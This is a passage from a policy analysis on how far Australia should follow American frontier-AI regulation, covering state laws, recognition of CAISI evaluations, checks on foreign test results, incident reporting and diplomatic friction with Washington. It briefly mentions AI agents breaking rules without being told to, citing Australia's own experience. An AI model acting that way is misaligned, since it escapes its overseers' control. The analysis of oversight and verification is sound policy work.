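The three state laws are a good argument for common rules. A developer that has written a framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to start with the documents they already have. If Australia accepted the same document, complying with its fifth duty would cost developers almost nothing extra. If it required a different format and different risk categories, a company might delay releases in a market of 28 million people.

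Common tests would also reduce the need for scarce staff. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work, and even fewer have the security clearance to see the correct answer. The Institute's budget would barely cover the evaluators that the parliamentary committee wants to place inside the companies. Repeating CAISI's weapons tests would probably be the worst use of that money, because the results should not differ between countries.

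CAISI gets unreleased models and works with classified information, but the Institute has no published right to either. An Australian test that began on release day would often finish after Australians had started using the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, a decision based on an earlier American test could be faster and better informed.

Schiff's point about competition also applies between countries. If only Australia requires a precaution, a developer can avoid it by launching elsewhere first. Companies gain less from choosing among countries as more governments require the same precaution.

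### The case for separate rules

American practice has changed too quickly for Australia to copy it safely. Ten days after President Trump signed the June order, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that this and other steps amount to a "de facto licensing regime". That may overstate it, since a licensing system normally has published conditions and the administration published none. But the think tank is right that American policy is unstable, and Hashim and colleagues likewise wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

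The rules have kept changing since then. In December the White House task force on AI gave frontier developers until the 31st to hire outside safety auditors, a few months after the president had told companies to police themselves. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state safety laws, but the revised version would not. Australian legislation written to match American policy as it stood in July would already need amending.

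American laws also have different priorities. Their reporting threshold of 50 serious casualties or US$1 billion in damage suits a state that wants to hear about disasters without receiving too many reports. A smaller incident could be a national scandal in Australia, as the Medicare break-in was. No American official had a duty to look for such incidents on Australia's behalf.

A developer can also redact its published documents to protect "the national security of the United States". That is reasonable in an American statute, but the Australian Signals Directorate may need some of the redacted details.

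In the Lowy Institute article *Australia's AI edge*, Vikas Kumar argued that Americans can debate how fast to push AI because many of the companies are theirs, whereas Australia has to cope with whatever arrives. He warned that a government that acts too slowly will depend on standards written elsewhere, while one that writes a rigid rule for each development will end up with institutions designed for older technology.

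The arguments for and against following the United States mostly concern different parts of the system, so Australia can follow it in some parts and not others. Australia would save money and lose little by matching American documents, definitions of computing power and weapons tests. It needs its own incident rules, because reports under the American rules cover different events and go to other governments. It probably needs its own behaviour tests too, because CAISI publishes little about whether agents break rules without being told to, which is the kind of failure Australia has experienced.

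### Recognising tests that Australia did not run

As a middle option between copying another country's approach and acting alone, Australia's regulator could accept results from foreign testers instead of requiring new tests. The parliamentary committee suggested something similar for labs that train their models abroad.

The American states already have a version of this for federal rules. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard counts as complying with California's reporting rule, but violating that standard also violates California law. The state must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

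New York also requires companies on the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal government. Illinois accepts a federal regime only if it includes independent audits.

Two of these ideas would suit Australia well. State law can make voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that opts in, and Australia could do the same with CAISI evaluations. A company could meet its Australian duty by completing one, and if it withdrew halfway, the Australian regulator could penalise it even though the American government could not. A rule like New York's would give the Australian government its own copy, so it would not have to wait for an American agency to share one.

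But a state has an easier decision than Australia. New York elects members of Congress and can argue about federal policy in American courts. If the quality of federal testing fell, Australia might learn of it late and could do little except withdraw its recognition. It would need to see more than a certificate before trusting a result:

- *The version.* The testers should identify exactly which model they examined, and the developer should confirm that Australians are getting the same one. A significant update should require a new test.
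- *The conditions.* The result should state which safeguards were on, what tools the model had and how much computing power the testers spent.
- *The number of attempts.* A report that a model "did not complete" an attack means little without it. If a model fails *n* independent attempts out of *n*, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at the 95 per cent level is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 10 failures, *p* is about 26 per cent. For 100 failures, it is about 3 per cent.
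- *A sample of the records.* Australian staff should be able to read some of the transcripts and repeat some of the tests.
- *The tester's interests.* The regulator should know who paid for the work, who chose the tester and whether the developer could remove anything from the report.
- *Permission to act.* A result that officials may read but not use would leave the regulator unable to explain a decision or defend it in court.

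Checking a sample of transcripts takes much less work than repeating a whole evaluation. If the testers had scored one transcript in 20 wrongly, the Institute would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error by checking 60 transcripts chosen at random. Two or three skilled people could do that in a few days. They would also have to examine the tasks, because checking the scores would not reveal a badly designed test.

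The last condition is the hardest to meet for weapons tests. ASD could read a classified American result, but the regulator might have to tell a company that its model had failed without saying why. The American testers could agree on a short unclassified finding for each model, such as whether it gave meaningful help with a chemical weapon, while ASD kept the evidence.

Recognition also needs a fallback that lets the Australian regulator require its own evaluation if the developer or the American government refuses to share a result. Without that power, an official would have to block the product or accept the certificate, and would probably accept it.

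American documents would satisfy some of the six duties much better than others. From 2028 an Illinois audit report could be good evidence that a company follows its published framework, and Australians will be able to read the redacted copy. The audit wouldn't replace an evaluation of the model, but a CAISI test could if the Australian government received the results. There is no adequate American substitute for incident notices at present, since the Medicare break-in would not have produced an American report that Australia could accept.

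Australia might also produce tests that other countries recognise. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September, argues that a country without frontier labs makes a credible verifier because it has no national champions to favour and no use for a rival's secrets. It cites nuclear testing as a precedent. In 1996 Australia rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from deadlocked talks by taking the text to the United Nations General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. The article proposes research into similar checks on AI, such as using a data centre's electricity use to tell whether it is training a model.

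The nuclear comparison is useful, but a seismic station can detect an underground explosion without the testing country's help, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's model or records. The article admits that Beijing would not regard a close American ally as neutral, and that the Institute has no mandate for verification. Australia also has a conflict of interest, which the article does not mention. Its ministers want OpenAI and Anthropic to build large data centres in the country, so an unfavourable assessment by an Australian tester could cost the government an investment.

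### Washington's objections and the wider diplomacy

Any Australian law on frontier AI will mainly bind American companies. The Trump administration already objects to Australia's under-16 social media ban and its plans for user safety. It is also angry about the levies on platforms that carry Australian news, according to TimesLIVE. Technology policy experts told the outlet that AI laws would further strain relations between the two countries.

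Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at the Queensland University of Technology, thought that the Australian government either did not expect a backlash or had decided that public concern about AI mattered more. Australian public opinion supports the second explanation. In a June Lowy Institute poll, conducted before Australians knew about the Medicare break-in, 64 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite, The Straits Times reported.

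In September the government began looking for partners beyond Washington. On the 21st, Australia and over 20 other governments, including Singapore's, endorsed an appeal to bring frontier AI models under control, according to The Straits Times. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had started the initiative on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly. Ministers used the Medicare break-in to strengthen their case for joining. On the 24th, Albanese told the assembly that the incident had been unacceptable and that the world needed standards to make AI work for people.

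A group of that size could make refusal more expensive for a developer, since it could mean withdrawing from 20 markets instead of one. Its members would first have to agree on the details. A shared definition of a reportable incident would be a good start because each member could enforce it under its own law.

On 19 November, nine days after Albanese announced the regulator, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He has repeatedly preferred voluntary commitments by the companies, as MeriTalk noted, so his objection was not aimed at Australia in particular.

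Australian negotiators can fairly reply that the six duties are hard to describe as discrimination against American business when California enforces two of them. Three American states already require frameworks and incident reports from the same companies, and three proposals in Congress would let the government block a release, which the Australian plan would not do. This reply would persuade a member of Congress who supports one of those proposals more easily than it would persuade the White House.

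Johanna Weaver, Australia's former chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations and now head of the Tech Policy Design Institute, told TimesLIVE that Australia's record of regulating technology despite American resistance positioned it to lead other countries. She said it was unclear whether Australia would choose to do so and how the United States would respond. The response could affect testing as well as trade. Australia has no published agreement with CAISI, so the US administration could withhold American test results from Australia without breaking any public commitment.
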